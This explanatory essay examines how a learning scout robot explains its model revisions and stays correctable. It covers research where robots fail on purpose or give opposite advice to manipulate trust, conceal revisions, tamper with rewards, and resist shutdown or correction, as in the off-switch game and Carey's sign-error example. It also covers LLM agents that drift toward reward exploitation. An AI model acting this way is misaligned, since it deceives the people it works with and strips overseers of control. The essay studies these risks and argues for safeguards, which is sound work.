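A robot that learns after every building cannot explain every change to its teammate. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to choose what to explain. A person's model of the task often differs from the robot's, so the robot suggests changes to the person's model that would make the robot's plan the best one in that model too. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes this as a search through the facts the robot could tell the person. To keep the explanation short, the robot can look for the smallest set of corrections that works.

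Suppose the robot recommends gear in a market building after a "clear" reading. The teammate still believes that the camera misses 5% of gunmen, and does not know that the market is more dangerous than the rest of the town. The robot tries the possible corrections, using the 22% threshold for wearing gear:

| Correction to the teammate's model | Danger after "clear" in the teammate's model | Best choice in that model |
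|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | No gear |
| The camera misses 30% of gunmen, not 5% | 12% | No gear |
| 60% of buildings here hold gunmen, not 30% | 7.3% | No gear |
| Both | 32% | Gear |

Neither fact alone justifies the advice, so the smallest explanation contains both. If the two models also differed slightly on the false-alarm rate, say 6% instead of 5%, the robot would leave that out, because the advice makes sense without it.

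There may be several smallest corrections. Suppose that on another street the robot believes that 90% of buildings hold gunmen, while the teammate believes that 60% do and again thinks the camera misses 5%. Correcting either belief raises the teammate's estimate from 7.3% to 32%, which is enough to justify gear. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value such theoretically equivalent corrections differently. If the robot said only "this street is more dangerous than you think", it would justify its advice, but the teammate wouldn't learn that the camera had got worse and would go on overrating it in the next street. After a revision, the robot should therefore tell its teammate what has changed, even if a different fact would justify the present advice equally well.

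The method also requires the robot to know what its teammate believes, and those beliefs change as the teammate watches the robot. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (Hanni and Zhang, 2021) describes a robot that collects valuables from a burning building. Its supervisor expects it to take the shortest route, but it is sensitive to heat and avoids a long corridor near the fire. After seeing this detour, the supervisor may expect the robot to avoid fire elsewhere too. The robot can therefore choose a route that makes sense given what it has already done, even if that route is slightly longer than the best one.

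Hanni and Zhang's robot assigns a probability to each of many models that the person might hold. After each action, it raises the probability of the models that would have predicted that action. In a simulated block-stacking task with 16 candidate models, the estimate of the person's belief moved slowly towards the robot's true model over ten problems, because most actions made sense under many of the models. The scout's revision would be even harder to notice this way, because it leaves the robot's advice unchanged outside the market.

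A robot that does not know what its teammate believes can let the teammate ask questions. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes an approach that turns a person's questions into constraints on the planning problem. The teammate might ask, "Why not go in without gear?" The robot would plan again with that restriction and reply that going without gear in this market building would lose 58 seconds on average, compared with 40 for wearing it. This works only if the teammate knows there is something to ask about.

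### How people judge a change

People are not good at judging updates without help. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, review earlier work in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. They also cite a study by Pareek and colleagues in which merely telling users that a model had been updated helped repair trust after failures. A notice alone could therefore restore trust even if the update was bad.

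In their own experiment, participants watched an agent move through a grid, where it could collect coloured balls or step into lava. They corrected the actions they disagreed with, and the system offered a new policy that agreed better with their corrections. They repeated this five times, and were told that an update could make the agent better or worse. One group was told only that the agent had been updated. The others saw the old and new policies side by side and could reject the new one. They saw the two policies on the grid where they had made the corrections, on a random grid, or on the grid where the policies' scores differed most.

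Participants who saw the grid with the largest difference were significantly better at telling whether an update had helped or harmed the agent. They were also less likely to assume that their own feedback had improved it, and better at judging how far to trust it in other situations. This suggests demonstrating the scout's update in the market district, where the old and new models give different advice, because they would appear identical elsewhere.

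One striking example can still mislead, since an update that does badly on one grid may be better on average. In the experiment, the system also selected the agent's policies from a bank that the researchers had trained in advance, so the agent did not learn from its participants in the usual sense. The differences may therefore have been easier to see than those from a gradual revision.

Showing more information does not always help. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) tested live feedback with 25 people who shared control of a robot in two assistive tasks. The robot inferred each person's goal and showed or spoke its guess as they worked. With feedback, the person and the robot agreed on the goal more, and the person had to correct the robot less often. But when the robot revealed the probabilities of all the possible goals, agreement and trust did not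 consistently improve. People might use a scout's confidence in a hidden threat differently, because it is harder to check than a guess about their own goal.

Reading the messages also takes time. If the scout's teammate needed ten seconds to read all four at each of 15 buildings, they would spend 150 seconds reading, a quarter of the time available. It would be better for the scout to show the confidence figure every time and the other three messages only after it revises its model, with the evidence available on request.

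*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) points out that people can gradually learn how reliable a system is if its accuracy stays the same, but not if it varies from one task to the next. A robot that revises its model creates a similar problem, because experience with the old version may be a poor guide to the new one. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalyses data from an earlier experiment to separate inertia from learning in people's expectations of an AI system. This distinction matters when designing messages, because a teammate who has not taken in that the robot has changed needs a clearer notice, while one who has overreacted needs more detail about what stays the same.

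### Robots that plan around a person's trust

Besides informing its teammate, the robot can include the teammate's trust as a variable in its decision model and choose actions partly for their effect on that trust. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues built such a robot to clear a table (*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, 2019). It had to remove three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time it reached for an object, the person could let it continue or step in.

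The robot treats trust as a hidden variable between 1 and 7, in the same way that the scout treats a camera fault. Success raises trust and failure lowers it. Trust in turn affects how likely the person thinks the robot is to succeed. If the person puts that chance at *b*, the model gives the probability that they let the robot continue as

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−[b × r_S + (1 − b) × r_F])

where *r_S* and *r_F* are the rewards for success and failure. For the glass these are 3 and −9. Someone who thinks the robot has a 90% chance of success lets it continue 86% of the time, and someone who thinks it has a 50% chance does so only 5% of the time. A dropped bottle has no penalty, so even the second person would usually let the robot pick up a bottle.

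The robot therefore started with the bottles and left the glass until last. The researchers compared it with a robot that ignored trust and started with the glass. In an online experiment, 201 people watched videos and stopped the first robot 31% less often than the second when it reached for the glass. In an experiment with a real robot arm, 20 people stopped it 71% less often. Teams with the first robot also earned significantly higher rewards in both experiments.

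The experiments support the planning method more clearly than the model of trust. Fitted to data from 222 people, the trust model predicted their choices only slightly better than a simpler model without trust, even though it had more parameters to adjust. It also uses one number for trust in the whole robot, so in the model, success with plastic bottles makes people more willing to let the robot handle glass. This did no harm in the experiments because the robot never dropped anything. If the robot had been good with bottles and bad with glass, handling the bottles first would have created false confidence.

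#### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues then calculated what the robot should do if it had a 90% chance of dropping the glass. The robot's attempt would have an expected reward of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, while the person could move the glass for a reward of zero. The robot therefore does better if the person distrusts it by the time it reaches for the glass.

The researchers let the robot fail on purpose and lowered the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3. In the resulting plan, the robot reaches for the can first to find out how much the person trusts it. If the person steps in, trust is already low, and the robot goes on to the glass without failing on purpose. If the person lets it continue, it drops the bottles on purpose and then reaches for the glass, expecting the person to stop it. Dropping all three bottles gives up a reward of 0.9, which is worthwhile if it raises the chance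 that the person rescues the glass by more than 0.9 ÷ 7.8, or about 12 percentage points.

The robot failed on purpose only in calculated plans and simulations, never while working with a participant. Over 10,000 simulated runs, it earned an average of −1.33, compared with −1.67 for a robot that tried to maximise trust. This small gain depends on Chen and colleagues' assumption that people do not expect the robot to deceive them. A person who noticed that the failures were deliberate might stop trusting anything it did.

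Honest communication would be a more obvious solution. The robot arm could not speak, so the planner had no way to warn the person about the glass. Chen and colleagues argue that people may ignore a warning from a machine that has worked well for a long time, citing Tesla drivers who are told to keep their hands on the wheel. That is a reason to make warnings more convincing, for instance by showing the robot's record with glasses, but it does not justify faking failures with bottles.

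#### Giving the opposite advice

*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) reports another form of manipulation, found in a simulated mission based on the scouting task. The robot advises a person whether to wear protective gear at each of 15 sites. The paper compares two assumptions about how people with little trust in the robot respond to its advice. The *disuse model* assumes they ignore it and use their own judgement, while the *reverse psychology model* assumes they do the opposite.

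Under the reverse psychology model, a person whose trust is 33% follows the robot's advice with a probability of 33% and does the opposite with a probability of 67%. If the robot thinks they should wear gear, its best move is to advise them not to. This advice will usually look wrong afterwards, which reduces trust further and makes the person more likely to do the opposite next time. The robot therefore has a reason to keep trust low once trust is below about half. Under the disuse model it has no such reason, because it gains nothing from being ignored by someone with worse information.

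To discourage manipulation, Guo and colleagues gave the robot a bonus whenever its advice matched what was actually at the site. The table gives their results for an accurate robot and a person whose trust starts at 33%. Rewards are negative because they measure lost time and health, so a figure closer to zero is better.

| What the robot assumes about a distrustful person | What the person really does | Reward without bonus | Reward with bonus |
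|---|---|---|---|
| They do the opposite | The opposite | −768 | −833 |
| They do the opposite | Use their own judgement | −809 | −763 |
| They use their own judgement | The opposite | −878 | −877 |
| They use their own judgement | Use their own judgement | −711 | −713 |

Manipulation helps the team only if people do the opposite of what a robot they distrust says. If they use their own judgement instead, a robot that expects them to do the opposite performs worse than an honest one and ends with much less trust (0.22 instead of 0.48). Guo and colleagues cite evidence of reverse psychology between people, but did not test whether people treat robots this way. Doing the opposite was not among the four common patterns of behaviour in the 2018 scouting experiment.

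The bonus is also an incomplete safeguard. It is worth about 30 points at the first site but less than a tenth of a point at the last, where the robot went back to giving misleading advice to people who distrusted it.

### When hiding a revision pays

The same incentives can lead a robot to conceal that its model has changed. The teammate described earlier wears gear whenever the robot is less than 90% confident. If the robot reports its new confidence of 88%, this habit will add about three and a half minutes on average in an ordinary town of 15 buildings, compared with following the robot's advice. A robot that scores itself on time, and has learned that the teammate does this, would score better if it kept reporting 98%.

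But the teammate may have good reasons for caution that the robot's reward function omits. If they count the harm of an injury as heavily as the delay, the 12% danger after a "clear" reading exceeds their 11% threshold, so by their own standards they should wear gear. The false report saves time by taking this decision away from them. More generally, a robot gains by misleading someone whenever it predicts that an accurate belief would lead them to a choice its own reward function scores lower. A reward function that matched the teammate's priorities would remove many of these cases, but not those where the robot expects the teammate to make a mistake.

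A firm rule protects people better than a bonus for honesty, which a large enough gain can outweigh. Chen and colleagues' robot could drop bottles on purpose only because the researchers had added deliberate failure to its list of actions. Without that option, it reached for the glass first, while trust was still low enough for the person to step in. In the scout, engineers could separate the reporting software from the planning software. The reporting software would calculate the confidence figure directly from the robot's belief and send the same four messages after every revision, whether or not a person also has to approve the change. The planner could choose which building to scan next but could not alter or withhold a message. A similar rule would require each recommendation to be the action the robot thinks is best for the teammate to take. An honest robot would then get worse results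 with someone who did the opposite of everything it said, as in the first row of the table.

These rules do not cover every way a robot can influence trust. It could deliberately scan a building from a poor angle, which would look like an ordinary action, or begin with easy buildings to appear more reliable than it is. Engineers could design the planner to ignore any benefit from changing trust and use its estimate of trust only to predict what the teammate will do. That would remove the reason to fail deliberately, but also the reason to start with the bottles, which helped people work with a capable robot. A safeguard with a smaller drawback is to report reliability separately for each kind of task, so that people do not take success with bottles as evidence of reliability with glass.

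## Could an agent revise its model in its own favour or learn to ignore its overseers?

A robot that gains by hiding a revision from its teammate might also gain by choosing a convenient revision. It could set its camera's miss rate to zero to raise the score it expects, or conclude that its supervisor is wrong too often to be worth obeying. Its freedom to do this depends on whether it can choose its updating rule or only apply a fixed one.

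### Updating by a fixed rule

After one confirmed miss, the scouting robot put the chance that its camera was dead at 29%. Suppose the teammate now offers to test the camera with a dummy weapon. A dead camera always misses the dummy and a working one misses it 5% of the time, so the robot expects a miss with a probability of 32.5%. A miss would raise the probability of a fault to 89%, and a detection would lower it to zero. Weighted by how likely each result is, the average is

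0.325 × 89% + 0.675 × 0% ≈ 29%

which is the probability the robot already had. The same is true of any test. If *H* is a hypothesis and the *E*ₖ are the possible results, then

Σₖ P(Eₖ) × P(H | Eₖ) = Σₖ P(H and Eₖ) = P(H)

This property is called *conservation of expected evidence*. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, call it a reflection principle, meaning that an agent's present belief equals the belief it expects to hold later.

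A robot that follows Bayes' rule therefore cannot plan to become more confident in its camera, but it can expect to become better informed. Before the test, it believes there is a 71% chance that the camera works and a 29% chance that it is dead, so the probability it gives to the camera's true condition averages 59%. It expects the test to raise that average to 94%. *The principle of predicted improvement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses this expected improvement.

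The restriction no longer applies if the robot can decide how to treat a result after seeing it. Suppose it accepts every detection but dismisses every miss as a fluke. The probability of a fault then falls to zero after a detection and stays at 29% after a miss, for an average of 9%. The robot can therefore expect, before the test, to become more confident in its sensor.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) make a similar distinction. A standard learning algorithm changes its behaviour as data arrive, but it follows a single policy throughout, so they do not count its learning as self-modification. By their definition, a robot that learns its miss rate by a fixed rule does not modify itself, even though its decision model changes.

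Under a fixed rule, the robot can still choose its evidence. This choice can't shift its average belief, but it can affect how often its belief crosses a threshold that other people act on. If engineers withdraw any robot that puts the probability of a fault above 50%, they will withdraw this one about one time in three if it runs the dummy test and never if it skips the test.

### When free evidence is unwelcome

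Normally the robot has a good reason to accept the test. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent never lowers its expected utility by looking at free evidence before it decides. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces the idea to a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

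To see how the proof works, give the robot 60 points per building minus the seconds that the team loses there. Following a working camera then earns 44.5 points, following a dead one earns 6, and advising gear everywhere earns 20. The table splits each option's expected score according to how the test would turn out:

| Robot's advice | Part from cases where the camera misses the dummy | Part from cases where it detects the dummy | Total |
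|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the camera | 3.3 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| Gear everywhere | 6.5 | 13.5 | 20.0 |
| Whichever is better after the test | 6.5 | 30.0 | 36.5 |

Without the test, the robot has to pick one of the first two rows. With it, the robot can pick the larger number in each column. Good's proof rests on the fact that adding up the largest entries can never give less than the largest total:

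Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

where *f*(*j*, *k*) is the part of option *j*'s expected score that comes from result *k*. Here the gain is 3.2 points per building, the same as the 3.2 seconds that the test saved in the earlier calculation.

Now suppose that engineers withdraw the robot if the camera misses the dummy, and that a robot out of service earns nothing. This removes the 6.5 points, so the robot's expected score is 30.0 if it takes the test and 33.3 if it avoids it. By its own scoring, the robot therefore does better if nobody finds the fault.

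This doesn't contradict Good, because his theorem assumes that evidence changes what the agent knows but not its options. London and Mohseni list several ways the guarantee can fail. One is that other people's responses to the information can make everyone worse off, a point they credit to a 1971 paper by Hirshleifer. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, go further and argue that the theorem itself may be false. They would replace "look before you leap" with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question.

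The test is still worth as much to the team as before. After a miss, the team would wear gear everywhere with or without the robot, so it loses no time when the robot is withdrawn. The conflict comes entirely from a scoring rule that counts the robot's service instead of the team's time. If the robot still earned 20 points per building after its withdrawal, it would again choose the test. Designers could easily create the wrong rule by accident, for instance by stopping the recording of rewards when a robot goes out of service.

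### Changing the input or the goal

An agent can also raise its score by interfering with the information it uses to calculate that score. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, represent this with a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. The scout's delusion box could be a filter that deletes reports of injuries.

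They consider four idealised agents with unlimited computing power. One seeks rewards, another seeks a fixed goal, a third tries to predict its observations correctly and a fourth tries to learn as much as possible. The reward-seeking agent uses the box to give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If it could otherwise earn an average reward of *r*, it will use the box whenever the probability that such a box exists exceeds 1 ÷ (2 − *r*), and may use it at lower probabilities. This threshold is 67% for an agent that could otherwise earn half the maximum. The agents that seek a goal or correct predictions use the box too. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids relying on it, because invented observations teach it nothing about the world. However, this agent would not be a good scout, because it would scan whatever surprised it most.

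Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's code. Under the conditions they describe, the reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, since only a change to its code could interrupt its stream of perfect rewards. They present most of these results as arguments, not full proofs. No real machine has unlimited computing power, but the incentive doesn't seem to require it, since the scout only has to discover that deleting a report raises its score.

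One reply is to define the reward on the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. The scout would then lose points for any injury it believes has happened, even if no report arrives, so deleting reports would no longer help. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends this approach but notes that it requires an accurate model. For example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while drying its hair, whatever its goals. This requirement is awkward for a robot that revises its own model, because an inaccurate revision would also make the reward unreliable.

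#### Judging by present or future goals

Everitt and colleagues ask when an agent that can rewrite itself would want to. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command, it can replace its goal of winning with one that awards the maximum score of 1 at every step. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future:

| Type of agent | Goals by which it judges the future | Does it foresee how the change will alter its behaviour? | Result |
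|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have then | Makes no difference | Seeks out the change |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | No | Indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goals | Yes | Makes only harmless changes |

If the program values each step 10% less than the one before, a score of 1 at every step is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. Playing chess honestly cannot beat that total, so the hedonistic program types the command. The realistic program refuses because it counts the games it would lose afterwards. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already described an agent that keeps its goals for this reason, but that agent changes itself only when it expects a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues show that a realistic agent stays safe even if it breaks ties arbitrarily.

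Their theorem covers changes to goals and behaviour but takes the agent's beliefs as given. It therefore doesn't directly cover a scout that edits its miss rate, but the same comparison can be made by hand. On the earlier street where 90% of buildings hold gunmen, a robot with a 5% miss rate loses an average of 58 seconds if it goes in without gear after a "clear" reading, compared with 40 seconds if it wears gear. If the robot set its miss rate to zero, it would call every such building safe and expect to lose no time by going in without gear. By its present model, doing so would lose an average of 18 seconds more per building than wearing gear, so a robot that judges the edit by that model will leave the miss rate unchanged.

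The same caution can block a justified correction. Suppose the true miss rate is 30%, but the robot's present model sets it at 5% with no uncertainty, and an engineer wants to change it. The corrected robot would advise gear after a "clear" reading in the market district. That would waste 27 seconds per building according to the present model, so the robot has a reason to resist the engineer. It would accept the correction only if its model already included uncertainty about the miss rate.

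Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem for goals. If the designers specified the original goals badly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix them. It may also modify itself to stop learning if learning would change its goals, or to stop exploring if exploring lowers its expected score. The theorem also does not rule out the chess program tampering with the chessboard software, which would change its input but not its goals.

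Some changes of values are harmless. London and Mohseni describe an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange and see only a choice between sharing and fighting. On reflection, the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can get what they care about. London and Mohseni prove that such reflection has positive expected value under broad conditions. One of these is that the agent's present valuation of an option equals the valuation it expects to have after reflecting. This condition extends conservation of expected evidence to values, and it excludes an agent that revises its goals because it expects to like the result. Such a condition matters because, as Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection*, an agent that learns values is in effect selecting the values it will have.

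### Learning how often the overseer is wrong

If a robot can treat a person's report as another sensor, it can also estimate how reliable that person is when they tell it to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple model of the choice the robot then faces. The robot has an action in mind but doesn't know how much the action is worth to the person. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, which has a value of zero, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

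Suppose the action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once yields 8 − 2 = 6 on average. A person who always decides correctly would permit the action only when it is good, so deferring to them yields 8 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compare this to the theorem on free evidence, since the person's decision gives the robot information about the action.

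People make mistakes, however. If the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, deferring yields

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 10 = 8 − 10e

which is more than 6 only while *e* is below 20%. At exactly 20%, an order to stop leaves an even chance that the action was good, so it no longer gives the robot a reason to stop.

The robot can learn *e* by counting, as it learned its camera's miss rate. If it starts from one error in ten decisions, its estimate is 10%. One observed error raises the estimate to 2 ÷ 11 = 18%, and a second raises it to 3 ÷ 12 = 25%, so the robot stops deferring. It also stops if two errors fall anywhere in the first four decisions. A person whose true error rate is 10% has about a 5% chance of making that many errors in four decisions. Deferring to this person is worth 7, so the robot loses 1 point per decision by acting alone. It also stops collecting the decisions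 that could have corrected its estimate, just as a robot that abandons its camera never learns that the camera was fine. If the robot had started from ten errors in a hundred decisions, it would have stopped deferring only after 13 errors in a row.

The robot must often guess whether the person was wrong to stop it, because an action that never happened leaves no result to check. If it estimates that the person errs 10% of the time, it should put the chance that an order to stop was mistaken at 31% and count that order as 0.31 of an error. If it instead trusted its own view that the action was probably good, it would count every such order as a full error, and two correct orders would be enough to make it stop deferring.

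When the probability *p* that the action is good is at least one half, the robot in this example defers if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, meaning that the person is wrong less often than the robot would be by acting alone. Overconfidence therefore makes the robot harder to correct. With these payoffs, a scout that puts the probability of danger in a building at 2.2% would defer only to someone who errs less than 2.2% of the time. After correcting its camera's miss rate to 30%, it would put that probability at 12% and defer to anyone who errs less than 12% of the time.

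A robot that stops trusting the person will not always act. If the bad outcome were worth −100, acting would lose 12 on average, so the robot would switch itself off.

Later work relaxes other assumptions of the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) confirms that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is very certain of what a person wants and knows that the person is irrational. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot that faces an imperfect person will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an agent may not value learning, or may doubt that it will learn what people prefer.

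In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the robot has information that the person lacks, as the scout does when it alone sees the sensor readings. Under the best joint strategy, the robot sometimes avoids shutdown even if the person is perfectly rational. Letting them exchange a limited amount of information never lowers their expected payoff, but it can make the robot defer less, so better communication doesn't necessarily make the robot easier to stop.

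All of this is theory, and most of it concerns a single decision. A robot needs repeated interaction to build up a record of someone's errors, but both the original paper and the signalling paper leave repeated interaction to future work. The calculation with two errors shows that ordinary sensor learning could end deference, but not how often this would happen with a real robot.

### Fully updated deference

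Even a person who never errs becomes less useful to the robot as it learns. If the robot is 99% sure that its action is good, asking a perfect overseer is worth only 0.1 points, and a short delay could outweigh that. *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general objection to relying on an agent's uncertainty. People might tell an uncertain agent that it should let them shut it down because they know something about its proper goal that it does not. But the agent would do better still by observing them until it has learned what they know, after which it would have no reason to defer.

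Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains that Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the argument in response to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which includes the researchers behind the off-switch game. It gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure about the colour, so it has a reason to ask people about that, but not about whether they want paperclips.

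In the game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal. They concede that if there were other sources, the robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

The obvious reply is that an agent no longer needs correction once it has correctly learned what people want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, reports a theorem by Milli and colleagues that if the robot's beliefs about people's goals are correct, departing from their orders does no harm on average. The dispute is therefore about what happens when those beliefs are wrong.

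#### One wrong sign

Carey tested this case with a small example. A system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the person knows which. In 10% of systems, a programmer has made a sign error, so the system values the bad version of the risky action at +54. When the person signals that the action is the bad version, the faulty system interprets the signal correctly and therefore values going ahead more highly.

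The system is faulty and the risky action is bad 5% of the time, which contributes 0.05 × −50 = −2.5 to the average result. No outcome in the game is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does. An off switch that the system can choose whether to obey doesn't help, because the faulty system has no incentive to obey it.

If engineers force the system to shut down on command, the person can always ask for the safe action and stop any system that does something else. The person then gets 1 from the 90% of systems that work and 0 from the rest, an average of 0.9. This advantage disappears if the faulty system can avoid the place where the switch works. Rewarding the system for shutting down makes it shut down all the time. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing makes it nearly indifferent, so even a trivial benefit from avoiding the switch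 is enough to make it do so.

Carey chose the numbers to show that failure is possible, so they are little evidence of how common it is. But this kind of error is fairly ordinary, and further learning would not remove it, because none of the models the system considers has the correct sign.

*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a system that learns people's values will shut down when asked. Two of these conditions are that the person never requests shutdown needlessly and that the system knows everything the person has observed. A scouting robot would often fail to meet the second condition, because it stays uncertain about a building its teammate has just walked into.

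*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows more broadly that no single reward function can make an agent that maximises its discounted sum satisfy all five standard criteria for *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to accept correction. The result applies to POMDPs in which the agent can shut down for a reward of zero or tamper with its rewards, permanently replacing them with a constant more than twice as high as any ordinary reward. Like the hedonistic chess program, the agent counts the replacement rewards as real, so the result does not cover agents that judge tampering by their present goals. The paper proposes ranking separate safety rewards above the task reward.

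### When overruling a person is right

An agent that always obeys people can also do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether an agent's readiness to overrule people is desirable, as Milli and colleagues hold, or a flaw, as Carey does.

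In the example with the two counted errors, suppose the person really is wrong 25% of the time. A working robot that always defers then averages 5.5 per decision instead of 6. A faulty robot might believe the usual odds apply when its every action is in fact worth −10. It loses 10 each time if it acts alone, but only 2.5 on average if it defers, because the person stops three actions in four. Always deferring is therefore the better policy if more than about 6% of robots have this fault. If the faulty actions were worth −100, the threshold would be below 1%.

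The designers have to make this calculation before deployment rather than leave it to the robot, because a robot with an unsuspected fault assigns that fault a probability of zero. This seems to me the strongest point on Carey's side, and it applies even when the overseer is wrong quite often. The toddler example supports giving the switch to a competent adult rather than letting the car decide whom to obey.

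A scout can also disagree with its teammate without resisting them. If it thinks they have misjudged a building, it can discount their report, keep its own estimate and repeat its warning. It can still stop when they tell it to, provided its estimate of their reliability doesn't affect whether the switch works.

### Agents that already revise themselves

Agents built on language models can rewrite their own notes and tools, and in some systems their own weights, so researchers can observe what such changes do. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examined four parts of themselves that these agents change: the underlying model, the memory, the tools and the workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows). It calls changes that lead to unforeseen or harmful results *misevolution*.

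Harmful results appeared even in agents built on the best language models of the time. In some cases, the effects of the agents' safety training gradually weakened. In others, the agents created or reused insecure tools, or began to exploit their reward signal during deployment. This last result is the closest to a robot revising its model in its own favour. Adding instructions to the prompt reduced the problems but came nowhere near solving them.

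In Nakayashiki's 2026 experiment, which isolates one such route through memory, models read lessons from an unlucky failure and then chose the worse tool more often. In both studies, an agent can drift into bad behaviour while trying to improve at its task, even if it isn't seeking a flattering model or a weaker overseer. This makes such failures easier to produce than the deliberate ones in the theory.

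The evidence bears most directly on robots that plan with a language model or keep written notes. A scout that can revise only its estimate of its camera's miss rate, by a fixed rule, has far fewer ways to drift than one that also writes its own instructions. Suppose a supervisor once orders the second scout to stop, but the order arrives too late and the mission happens to go well. The scout might write a note that such orders are often unnecessary, which it would then read before every later mission.

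## How can revisions be limited and checked?

Engineers can decide when a robot may revise its model, how far a revision may go and what evidence must support it. Each limit also delays or blocks some good revisions, so engineers have to account for the time lost and the injuries caused as a result.

### During the mission or after it

Suppose the scout's camera fails after the fifth of 15 buildings. If engineers have frozen the model until they can review it after the mission, the robot keeps trusting "clear" readings, and its teammate walks into an average of three gunmen in the last ten buildings. If the robot may revise its model during the mission, and advises gear everywhere after two misses in a row, that average falls to 1.8. The team's average loss over the whole mission also falls, from 618 seconds, which is more than the ten minutes available, to about 563.

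Revising during the mission cannot prevent the first two injuries, and it sometimes makes the robot stop using a healthy camera. A healthy camera misses two gunmen in a row in just under 1% of missions. The unnecessary use of gear that follows adds about 1.2 seconds to the average mission, so revising early saves time overall if the camera stops working this way in more than about 2% of missions. Misses with a shared cause, such as an unlit street, would raise that threshold.

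After the mission, engineers can inspect the lens, repeat the test with a dummy weapon and question the teammate. If the robot can take only temporary precautions during the mission, and engineers decide on lasting changes after this review, a mistaken precaution affects only that mission.

### Limits on what a revision can do

The simplest limit is a permitted range for each probability, and engineers should choose the minimum and maximum based on the advice the robot would give. On a street where 90% of buildings hold gunmen, the robot advises gear after a "clear" reading only if it puts the miss rate above about 3%, so a minimum of 4% ensures that it keeps advising gear there. A maximum of 60% would be too low for the rest of the town, where the advice changes only at 63%, because the robot could never change its advice there in response to a dead camera.

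The danger after a "clear" reading rises steadily with the miss rate, so engineers only need to check the lowest and highest miss rates in the range. But with ten adjustable probabilities, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of lowest and highest values, and the worst case may lie between them.

Engineers can also add a *shield*, a fixed layer of software that checks each action and vetoes any that breaks a rule. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies shields to learning from stored data. The scout's shield could block the verdict "safe" whenever a sensor has read "danger", whatever the revised model recommends. Where 30% of buildings hold gunmen, this veto does no harm, because even if the camera raised an alarm in every empty building, an alarm would still mean a 29% chance of danger, enough to justify gear. But the shield cannot catch dangers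 the camera misses, because it relies on the same readings as the planner, including a false "clear" from a dead camera.

A robot needs an alternative when its action is vetoed, so engineers can give it a *fallback controller*, a simple policy they have already tested. For the scout, this could be using gear in every building, which would take 200 seconds for the last five buildings. The previous version of the model would be a poor fallback after a camera failure, because it treats the camera as reliable.

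The robot can log every revision with the old value, the new value and the evidence, so that engineers can undo it. For example, if three reported misses turn out to be lies, deleting them lowers the Beta estimate of the miss rate from 17% back to 5%. If the robot discounts old data, the order of events matters, so engineers have to replay the whole log without the lies. A rollback cannot recover readings that the robot didn't take while it distrusted its camera. It also leaves the teammate with habits suited to the model that engineers removed.

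### Adopting a policy only if it is unlikely to be worse

*Safe policy improvement* puts the burden of proof on the new policy. The robot acts on its old policy and stores the results, and a program then uses this record to compute a better one. Simão, Suilen and Jansen (2023), in *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers*, extended the method to POMDP policies with memory. They want the new policy π′ to satisfy

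V(π′) ≥ V(π) − ζ, with probability at least 1 − δ

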